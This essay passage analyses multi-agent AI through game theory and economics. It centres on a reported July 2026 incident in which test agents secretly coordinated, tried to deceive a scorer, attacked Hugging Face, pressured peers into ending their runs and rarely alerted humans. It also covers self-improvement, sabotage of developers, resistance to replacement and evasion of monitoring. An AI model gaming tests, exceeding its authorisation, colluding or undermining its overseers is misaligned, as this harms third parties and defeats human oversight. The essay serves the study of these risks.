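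These limits show that some mediators can't be replaced in smaller groups, though the mediator in a particular game may be easier to replace. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results still require trust. Instead of trusting a mediator, members must trust that nobody can intercept their private messages, or that the register links each key to the right member. Companies that negotiate with each other could just hire an auditing firm, but on the internet, where alliances shift constantly, members may not have time to find one that everybody trusts.

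### An unplanned coalition in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant the agents in the test to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found when they spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

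The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and by the end of 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of one internal research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public.

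Most of these agents had the same problem. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must obtain a secret "flag" by exploiting a particular flaw in a program, but some of the flaws can't be exploited that way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

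*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents needed only about four hours to develop a general way of producing the flags without using the intended flaws. They didn't think this was enough, because they had read that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag. They therefore began joint projects to find out how the scorer worked and deceive it, and these projects led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so none of this improved their scores. Any explanation based on incentives therefore has to use the payoffs the agents believed they faced.

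As in the first of Halpern's games, agents in OpenAI's intended arrangement could do things together that none could do alone. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached by themselves. A test that is secure against one agent may therefore be insecure against many, and developers would have to try coalitions to find out.

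Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Of these 100, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 cited solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. These counts are rough, because METR didn't have time to check them in detail. They suggest that most agents joined for something they thought would help with their own task, so joining is weak evidence of altruism.

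### Unreliable members

The board also shows how a group of language-model agents copes when some members are unreliable. In one case, a file that several agents depended on disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not responding. Another agent had a copy. It announced a countdown so that others could object, and restored the file when none did. When the responsible agent came back, it thanked the other for taking over. The team was immune to the loss of one member because another had kept a copy of the file and had a rule for stepping in.

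Other failures did spread. One agent wrongly predicted when a wave of restarts would hit the agents' computers and persuaded others to hurry their plans. Another proposed a risky step and gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto it. Some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work.

The group also depended heavily on its coordinators. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. The eleven most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by then, and the attack slowed considerably. It had also revealed little about the scorer, so the loss of the coordinators may not be the only reason it slowed.

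Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Agents then started signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day, out of roughly 63,000 non-file messages on the board. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

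This falls short of the trusted register in the last row of the table. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first posted the key, but nothing connected the key to a particular agent. A hostile agent could have posted ten keys and passed for ten members, and the bounds on group size are of little use without a reliable count of members.

Bad goals, like bad information, could spread through a group. OpenAI reports that agents didn't consistently distrust goals that other agents gave them. One agent wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, recognised that its instructions didn't allow this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A group immune to this kind of spread would need members that check such requests against their original instructions.

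At least once, an agent's objection stopped another from acting. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board for permission. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But the second agent was probably also involved in the attack, and METR found that ethical doubts seldom changed what agents did.

### Why some agents ended their own runs

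Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk its own task, or give it up, so that others could learn something. For example, an agent could submit its work early to find out how the scorer worked and arrange for information about the scoring to reach the board afterwards. Its run would be over by then, so it couldn't use the results. Other agents volunteered for trials that might crash them permanently. One tried to trigger a restart at another's urging and never reported back. Within ten minutes the others were worrying about its silence, and they eventually warned everyone not to repeat the test.

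Many volunteers thought they had little to lose. Some had already seen their flags and considered themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. Others had nearly used up their budget for the task. The main coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents with little budget left, and some recruiters pressed them hard. One recruiter told a hesitant agent that it was poisoned anyway, that the information would "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment.

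That agent had promised to take part and then tried to delay by two hours. It reasoned that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but that fairness and the value to others favoured going ahead. METR isn't certain that it went ahead. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about losing its chance. It gave in after concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

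Not all the agents agreed. The agent that first proposed sending back information about the scorer later prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission. It estimated that the program had a more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, chance of ruining its task and a less than 5% chance of being useful, so it deleted the program minutes before submitting.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma or a team?

Duclaux and colleagues cite these endings as behaviour that seemed irrational for the individual agents. Whether it was irrational depends on the agents' goals. Suppose an agent loses working time worth 1 by sharing a discovery, and the discovery is worth 3 to another agent. The table shows the first agent's utility under two goals.

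| First agent's goal | First agent's choice | Other shares | Other keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own result | Share | 2 | −1 |
| | Keep quiet | 3 | 0 |
| Both agents' results added up | Share | 4 | 2 |
| | Keep quiet | 2 | 0 |

An agent that cares only about its own result does better by keeping quiet, whatever the other agent does, and two such agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The dilemma doesn't arise if both agents care about the total result, because each then does better by sharing, whatever the other does.

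METR noticed no agents free-riding by reading the board and contributing nothing, though we would expect this from many players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with hundreds. Agents preferred work that helped with their own tasks, but they also freely posted discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and they rarely made explicit trades.

The cases where agents ended their own runs are stronger evidence, because the usual ways of sustaining cooperation between selfish players can't explain them. Repetition, reputation and punishment all depend on later consequences for the player, and an agent that has ended its run can't be rewarded or punished. A program equilibrium requires each side to know how the other's program will respond, but these agents had no access to one another's code.

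They still didn't need to value the group as much as themselves. Suppose an agent has a probability q of passing its task if it carries on, and ending its run would produce h extra passes among the others. If it values each of those passes w times as much as its own, it should end its run when w × h is greater than q. If 300 other agents would each become half a percentage point more likely to pass, h is 1.5. An agent with a 10% chance of passing would then end its run if w were more than about 0.07. With a 1% chance, 0.007 would be enough. In a large group, a slight concern for others can therefore justify an agent ending its run, especially if it thinks it has already failed. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to do so even then, though it might out of indifference.

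Selfish copies might also cooperate if each reasoned as though it were choosing for all of them. Suppose 100 copies each have a 10% chance of passing, and one could end its run to raise the others' chances to 12%. Each copy would favour the plan before knowing which one would stop, because its overall chance would be 0.99 × 12%, or about 11.9%. But the agents on the board already knew who would have to stop. In the reasoning that METR quotes, they appeal to total benefit, fairness and promises, which fits concern for the group better than selfishness.

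Recruiters had to apply pressure and volunteers weighed their own chances separately, so the agents weren't a team with a single objective. They look more like near-copies with similar problems, shared mistaken beliefs and a strong habit of helping one another.

That habit may have come from training. OpenAI trains some agents to work together on a task, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation of this teamwork. Its technical report describes an agent that left a note for others during training on 12 May because it needed a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own. The model that later drove the incident was in training then. OpenAI also found that severe cases of unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to that model. This supports the explanation, but a proper test would compare the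 model with one trained without any teamwork.

METR's analysis may also have exaggerated how well the group worked together. The transcripts were so long that AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and METR found that they made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Since the same model had taken part in the incident, METR couldn't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading, although it found no sign of this.

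The distinction matters for prevention because if agents collude in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each is tempted to report the others, and developers can try to strengthen that temptation. The agents here seem to have had little such temptation. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A reporting channel would remove the second obstacle. But an agent that cares about its peers would also weigh their losses, so it would need a larger reward for reporting than a selfish agent would.

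Near-copies also weaken the protection that comes from a large group. By the bounds above, a group of ten can tolerate two colluders and one unpredictable member if the other seven follow the plan. But if all ten are copies of a model that tends to join whatever its peers are doing, they all share that weakness, and adding ten more copies would only make the coalition larger. Using several models may not solve this, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, and two models from the same developer may have learned the same habits.

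## Economic models of AI that builds AI

The groups in the last section had a fixed membership. If AI systems build other AI systems, the current members help decide which agents join the group, and behaviour that is stable among the current members may not last. Some economic models address whether an AI would choose to build a stronger one, and others address whether its choice would matter, given that firms and rivals may build stronger AI anyway.

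### An economy where the strong take everything

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns every available resource into paperclips. Gans uses a "jungle" model, in which people get goods by force instead of trade. Each person has a strength between 0 and 1 and can take everything from anyone weaker. Using force consumes no resources, and people can't form alliances. An AI that is stronger than everyone and can always use more resources ends up with all of them.

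A new AI has no such strength, so Gans lets it buy some. Reaching strength s costs c(s), and the AI then takes everything owned by people weaker than s. Suppose people own 10 units in total, spread evenly along a scale of strength from 0 to 1. If c(s) is 4s², the AI does best at full strength, where it takes 10 units, pays 4 and keeps 6. If c(s) is 10s², it does best by stopping at one half, where it takes 5 units and keeps 2.5, because at full strength it would keep nothing. The paperclip catastrophe therefore requires power to cost little relative to what the AI can take with it. The AI must also pay for each increase in strength out of what it has already taken, so the first increases, against the weakest people, must cost almost nothing.

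### The AI's own control problem

Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. A paperclip AI could therefore build a research AI to find new materials for paperclips, but it would have to switch on a power-seeking AI to seize materials.

Whoever switches on an AI has a control problem, in Gans's definition, if three conditions hold:

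- The AI has different interests from the one who switches it on.
- It wants more resources than that agent and everyone weaker own together.
- It is stronger than that agent.

All three hold for the paperclip AI. Its power-seeking offspring would put every resource it could find into gaining more power, including the paperclip AI's own. Requiring the offspring to hand over any surplus wouldn't help, because there would be none. The paperclip AI expects to make some paperclips if it leaves the offspring switched off and none if it switches the offspring on, so it leaves the offspring off. It can safely build the research AI, which has no power to take anything. The research AI won't build a power-seeking AI either, because it would face the same control problem.

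Gans concludes that such AIs would have to get their resources through voluntary trade, and that their existence would leave people no worse off. The second conclusion is too strong even if the first is right, because a paperclip AI that buys a lot of steel raises the price for everyone else who needs it.

The paperclip AI might avoid the problem by giving its offspring the goal of collecting resources for it. Gans replies that the offspring could never be certain it had finished. Since being switched off is irreversible, it would keep running in case the paperclip AI needed it again, and keep gathering power in case more was needed. This argument is plausible if the offspring cares only about completing its task, but less convincing if it also takes into account how many fewer paperclips can be made because of the resources it uses.

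The proof also assumes that betrayal is certain. Suppose Gans's paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips alone, or 10,000 with the help of a loyal offspring, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the offspring will be loyal. Switching the offspring on is worth 500 expected paperclips, so an AI that maximises expected paperclips takes the risk. It would refrain only if the chance of loyalty were below 1%.

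Gans considers the first assumption the critical one. If an AI can rewrite itself and still pursue its original goals, it doesn't need a separate offspring, and the catastrophe is possible again. Goal stability, which designers usually want, would therefore remove this restraint. An AI that was bad at preserving its goals would have more reason not to modify itself.

### Why an AI might not want to improve itself

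Gans's two main premises are that an AI must use specialised offspring and that it can't make them share its goals. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, considers both debatable. Salib (2024) makes a broader case, based on three claims, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*.

He first claims that a more capable AI threatens a less capable one for the same reasons that it threatens people. A builder can't remove the threat just by copying its goal into its successor. If a paperclip AI's goal is to maximise the paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with the same goal will try to maximise its own production, and the two will compete for steel.

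The builder could instead have its successor trained on the same reward function, so that both get credit for the same paperclips. But an AI may not care about the function that trained it. Salib cites an agent that was rewarded for opening chests in a training environment that always had more chests than keys. When researchers moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, a paperclip AI that earned its training rewards by bending wire might come to value bending. Its successor, trained on the same rewards, might discover that casting paperclips is faster and come to value casting. The builder would then consider the successor a failure, even though it would make more paperclips.

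Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent avoided this because it had an explicit utility function and knew what each modification would do. The AI Salib describes has learned goals that are spread across billions of parameters, so it can't copy them into a successor until it can read them.

Salib's second claim is that AIs able to improve themselves will probably recognise this danger before they can prevent it. Most people can understand a film about machines that turn on their makers, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its builder intends. If AIs acquire these abilities in the same order, an AI that becomes able to improve itself will see the risk and wait. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

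The other orders in which AIs could learn these skills look worse, but Salib argues that the conditions that would make them likely are mostly reassuring. For example, if AIs learned alignment before self-improvement, they would have no reason to pause, but alignment would then be easier than AI research. People already do AI research, so they should be able to solve alignment soon too.

His third claim is that AIs could keep to this restraint as a group. There may be only a few of them at first, and they might be able to read one another's code. They might also corrupt data or add bugs to code to stop people from building better AI, especially since developers tend to switch off older models once they have better ones. Sabotage would be an odd way for the argument to succeed, since an AI that secretly undermines its developers is dangerous even if it slows progress.

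### When the restraint ends

Salib accepts that an AI able to align its successor loses this reason for restraint. The successor would then share the AI's goals, which may not match any person's. Until then, the AI's restraint gives people a chance to solve alignment first, but they may not use it. An AI can also start with improvements that hardly affect its goals, such as faster hardware. Salib replies that building a chip factory would attract attention and that a much faster mind might develop new priorities. But renting more computers would be easier to hide, and an AI made slightly more capable this way might be better able to work on alignment.

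Whether an AI chooses to improve itself also depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. Suppose it can achieve 10 units of its goal by staying as it is. An improved successor would achieve 40 if it shared the goal and 0 if it didn't, and the chance that it would share it is 20%. Improving has an expected value of 8, so the AI waits. If it also expects a 50% chance that its developers will soon replace it with a model that doesn't share its goal, the expected value of waiting falls to 5, and improving becomes the better choice. The threat of replacement, which Salib gives as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, could therefore push them towards self-improvement.

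Current AI systems show little sign of such reluctance. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes how he, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The AI did so after a single prompt and tried many kinds of changes when he asked it to improve the result. The new model was far weaker than its builder, so it posed no threat. Claude's large share of the work in Anthropic's AI research is more relevant because that research aims to produce stronger models. Still, Claude does this work because people assign it, while Salib's prediction concerns AIs that pursue their own goals.

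### Machines that make machines

An individual AI's restraint may make little difference if firms choose which AIs to use. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) study an economy in which firms use machines to make both consumer goods and more machines. The AI in each machine always turns the first h units of output into machines and the rest into goods for people. Every machine it makes carries a copy of its software. People decide how much electricity each machine gets and can always unplug it, so no AI seizes anything by force.

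Suppose the economy has one unit of electricity, and M machines that share it equally produce 4M/(1 + M) units of output. The machines last for one round, so they must make M replacements before people can consume anything. The efficient number of machines leaves the most for people.

| | Machines | Electricity for each | Total output | New machines | Goods for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient economy | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
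| Machines make only machines | 3 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, so one machine could stand for a million. For either row to be a market equilibrium, three conditions must hold:

- Each machine makes exactly one replacement, so that the supply of machines matches the demand.
- The amount of electricity that firms find most profitable to buy adds up to the whole supply.
- Firms make no profit, since otherwise more firms would enter.

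In the efficient economy, electricity costs 1. A firm sells one unit of goods for 1, spends that income on electricity, and sells its new machine for what the old one cost. It therefore makes no profit and has no reason to change anything.

Ely and Szentes then ask whether an equilibrium would survive a small copying error. Suppose a few machines appear with h = 1.5. With one unit of electricity, each makes one and a half copies of itself and only half a unit of goods. Whether their share grows depends on what buyers know about them.

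If buyers can read the software perfectly, a stable, efficient economy is possible but not guaranteed. The market can give machines that copy themselves too much a price of zero. At that price, a firm that runs one earns 0.5 from goods and nothing from the copies, but pays 1 for electricity, so it does better to leave the machine unplugged, and the faulty software dies out. But if every type of machine sold for 1, the firm would break even with the faulty type and have no reason to unplug it.

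If buyers can't distinguish the machines at all, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others. After ten generations they are nearly 58 times as numerous, provided they are still too rare to affect prices. The efficient economy is then unstable, and the only stable equilibrium is the one in which people consume nothing. In that equilibrium, each machine gets just enough electricity to make one unit of output, so no variant can make more than one copy of itself. A variant that sets aside part of its output for people makes less than one copy and disappears. Selection would therefore eliminate the restraint that Gans and Salib hope for, even if some AIs had it.

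### Why almost perfect monitoring isn't enough

The main result covers the cases in between, where buyers see a noisy measurement of how many machines the seller's machine made, and the price can depend on that measurement. Ely and Szentes prove that the economy without consumption is still the only stable equilibrium, no matter how small the noise is.

To see how the proof works, suppose the measurement can be wrong by at most 0.1 in either direction, with small errors more likely than large ones. (Specifically, the probability falls in a straight line from its peak at zero error to nothing at 0.1.) An efficient machine makes one copy, so its measurement lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives itself away only if its measurement is above 1.1, which happens 0.5% of the time. Even if buyers destroy all its copies whenever this happens, the average number that survive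 is

1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005

The faulty line therefore grows. But a line whose machines make 1.03 copies shrinks, because the market catches 4.5% of them and 1.03 × 0.955 is about 0.98. If a machine makes 1 + d copies, its advantage is proportional to d and its chance of being caught here is proportional to d², so the advantage is larger whenever d is small enough. More accurate measurement only reduces how many extra copies a variant can make and still spread.

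The result doesn't establish how quickly this happens. In the example, the line with 1.01 copies takes about 140 generations to double. If the measurement is ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing variant makes only 1.0001 copies and takes about 14,000 generations to double. That would be 14,000 years for machines that reproduce once a year, but less than ten days for software that copies itself every minute. Ely and Szentes also analyse only whether a small invasion grows, not the path from the efficient economy to the one without consumption.

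### What drives the collapse

The most important assumption seems to be that people can't edit the software and every machine installs its own on the new machines. If firms could wipe each new machine and install a program they trusted, a machine that made extra copies would no longer spread its software, and the invasion would stop. Firms would still need an uncorrupted copy of the program and a way to install it without interference from the old machines.

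The proof also depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that the noise has a continuous probability density, which therefore falls to zero at the largest possible error. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely instead, buyers could detect the machine with 1.01 copies 5% of the time. If they destroyed the copies they detected, only 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, would survive on average. The proof then fails for accurate measurements, and an efficient economy might be stable.

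Buyers in the model also treat a machine as efficient whenever an efficient machine could have produced the same measurement, however unlikely that measurement would be. A buyer who kept records might notice that one line of machines had averaged 1.01 copies over a hundred generations and refuse to buy from it. This would sometimes penalise an efficient line by mistake, but it would make slightly greedy machines much easier to catch.

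Prices can have a stronger effect if the AI cares about the firm it works for. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models AI systems that can divert computing capacity from useful work to their own ends. Diversion reduces firms' demand for labour, and the fall in wages makes the remaining useful AI work more valuable. An AI that depends on the firm's revenue for its computing budget then has less reason to divert more. But the model also has an equilibrium with a lot of diversion, so market prices may limit the damage without preventing it.

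### Two players and one button

Companies and governments can also decide not to let AI build better AI, and rivalry affects them too. Conitzer models two players who each decide whether to press a button that starts recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds a better AI, which builds a better one, and so on. A player who presses the button gains 1, but each process started causes expected damage of r to both players. If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with the first player's listed first.

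| | Second player starts | Second player refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First player starts | 1 − 2r, 1 − 2r | 1 − r, −r |
| First player refrains | −r, 1 − r | 0, 0 |

Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − r, whatever the other does. If r is 3/4, each player gains 1/4 by starting, but when both start, each ends up with −1/2 instead of 0, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is 1/4, both start and each gets 1/2, more than the 0 they would get if neither started. If r is 3/2, starting harms even the player who does it, so neither starts.

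Two such processes may do no more damage than one, though. Perhaps either every such process destroys humanity or none does, and nobody knows which. The total damage is then r whether one player starts or both do. If r is 3/2, a player whose rival refrains gets 0 by refraining and −1/2 by starting, so it refrains. A player whose rival starts gets −3/2 by refraining and −1/2 by starting, so it starts too. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both players refrain and one in which both start. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither goes off to chase a hare. Salib had suggested in a footnote that AI development might have this structure.

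Conitzer compares AI companies to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Either would avoid lighting candles if they lived there alone, but if one lights candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark. He thinks people could end up in this position out of habit, because they had always lit candles when only small, safe ones were available. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

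Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two extremes. The middle row below applies his payoffs to a case where the second process adds half as much damage as the first.

| Damage from a second process | Both start and benefit | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | Never | r above 1 |
| Half as much | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
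| None | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never |

An agreement to pause needs penalties or some other way to change the payoffs if the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a Stag Hunt each player only needs enough confidence that the other will refrain. If a second process adds no damage, a player should refrain when the probability that the other refrains is more than 1/r. This threshold is two thirds when r is 3/2 and 10% when r is 10, so a greater danger makes restraint easier to sustain, provided that both players recognise the danger.

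They may not. In October 2026, at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to ensuring the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the participants had different outcomes in mind. Some might imagine a faster version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and robots, and others one whose thinking people couldn't follow at all. Each of these outcomes implies a different r.

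Suppose the first player believes that r is 3/2, the second believes that it is 1/2, and both think that a second process adds no damage. The second player starts regardless of what the first does. The first would not have started alone, but now it starts too because it expects the damage anyway. One optimist is therefore enough to make a cautious rival start. If the damage adds up instead, the first player would be adding 3/2 of damage to gain 1, so it would not start. Expecting a rival to start is a good reason to start only if a second process adds little to the danger.

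The same payoffs could apply to Salib's self-improving AIs. In a Stag Hunt, reading one another's code might give them enough confidence to refrain from improving themselves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they could submit programs that refrain only if the other does. But neither method would restrain an AI whose code the others couldn't see, or a human laboratory that had already decided to go ahead.

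### Can markets reach a good outcome that somebody has chosen?

Even if nobody wants to stop AI from building AI, a government might try to steer the result. According to the Second Welfare Theorem, a government can achieve any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and leaving the rest to markets. The theorem requires certain conditions, such as a general preference for mixtures over extremes. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) asks what other conditions it would need in an economy where some AIs are much more capable than the institutions that govern them.

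Self-modification causes trouble because the government must choose prices and transfers to suit agents' current preferences. Suppose a person and a robot share 10 units of grain and 10 of electricity, and the government wants the person to have all the grain and 4 units of electricity. The robot wants only electricity. The government sets both prices at 1 and gives the person a budget of 14 and the robot a budget of 6. At those prices, the person would choose the intended bundle, and the robot would buy the remaining 6 units of electricity. But if the robot rewrites itself to want only grain before trading begins, they try to buy 16 units of grain when there are only 10. Prices then have to change, and the government no longer gets the outcome it intended. Copying causes a similar problem. If the robot splits into ten robots and each has a claim to be considered, the government no longer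 has a fixed list of whose welfare counts.

Perrier's theorem states that the standard method can reach a chosen outcome, and confirm that it has done so, only if seven conditions hold:

1. The set of welfare levels that the economy can produce has a suitable shape at the chosen point.
2. The list of agents whose welfare counts is fixed, or comes from a rule that doesn't vary with the context.
3. The government directly protects any right that no amount of goods could replace, such as a right not to be altered.
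4. If an AI has different preferences in different contexts, a stable rule determines which ones count.
5. No agent can manipulate another's preferences between the transfers and the trading, unless the arrangement already accounts for it.
6. Self-modification, copying, merging and splitting either don't affect the outcome, have a price, or are subject to rules about rights.
7. Anything that looks like the intended outcome to the government either is equally good or is something it can detect as a violation.

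The method fails if any of these seven conditions is unmet, but meeting them all doesn't guarantee success. Perrier also notes that another method might work where this one doesn't, so the theorem doesn't show that markets among self-modifying agents must go wrong.

Several steps of the proof add little to the definitions. For example, Perrier defines success as an outcome that the government can verify, so verification is unsurprisingly a condition. The argument for the sixth condition is that a plan made for one set of preferences may not suit another. That is true, but putting a price on self-modification wouldn't necessarily help, because a robot that can afford the price can still change its preferences and disrupt the plan. Rules that limit which changes the robot may make before trading look more useful.

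The first condition seems too strong as stated, because it depends on which numbers we use to represent preferences. Suppose a person and a robot each get half of one unit of electricity, and each wants more. They have nothing to trade, so a market supports this division. The condition requires weights for the two utilities that make the weighted total at least as high under the equal division as under any other. If utility is the amount received, such weights exist. If utility is the square of that amount, which represents the same preferences, each agent has a utility of 1/4. The condition then fails, even though the economy is the same, because giving everything to whichever agent has the larger weight always produces a higher total.

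The list is still a useful set of questions for designing such a market, and the seventh condition is probably the hardest to meet. It requires the institutions to catch every violation that matters, yet Perrier assumes that at least one AI far exceeds their ability to verify, respond to or enforce something relevant. The slightly greedy machines of Ely and Szentes are violations of this kind, because their share of the economy grows while they usually produce the same measurements as efficient machines.
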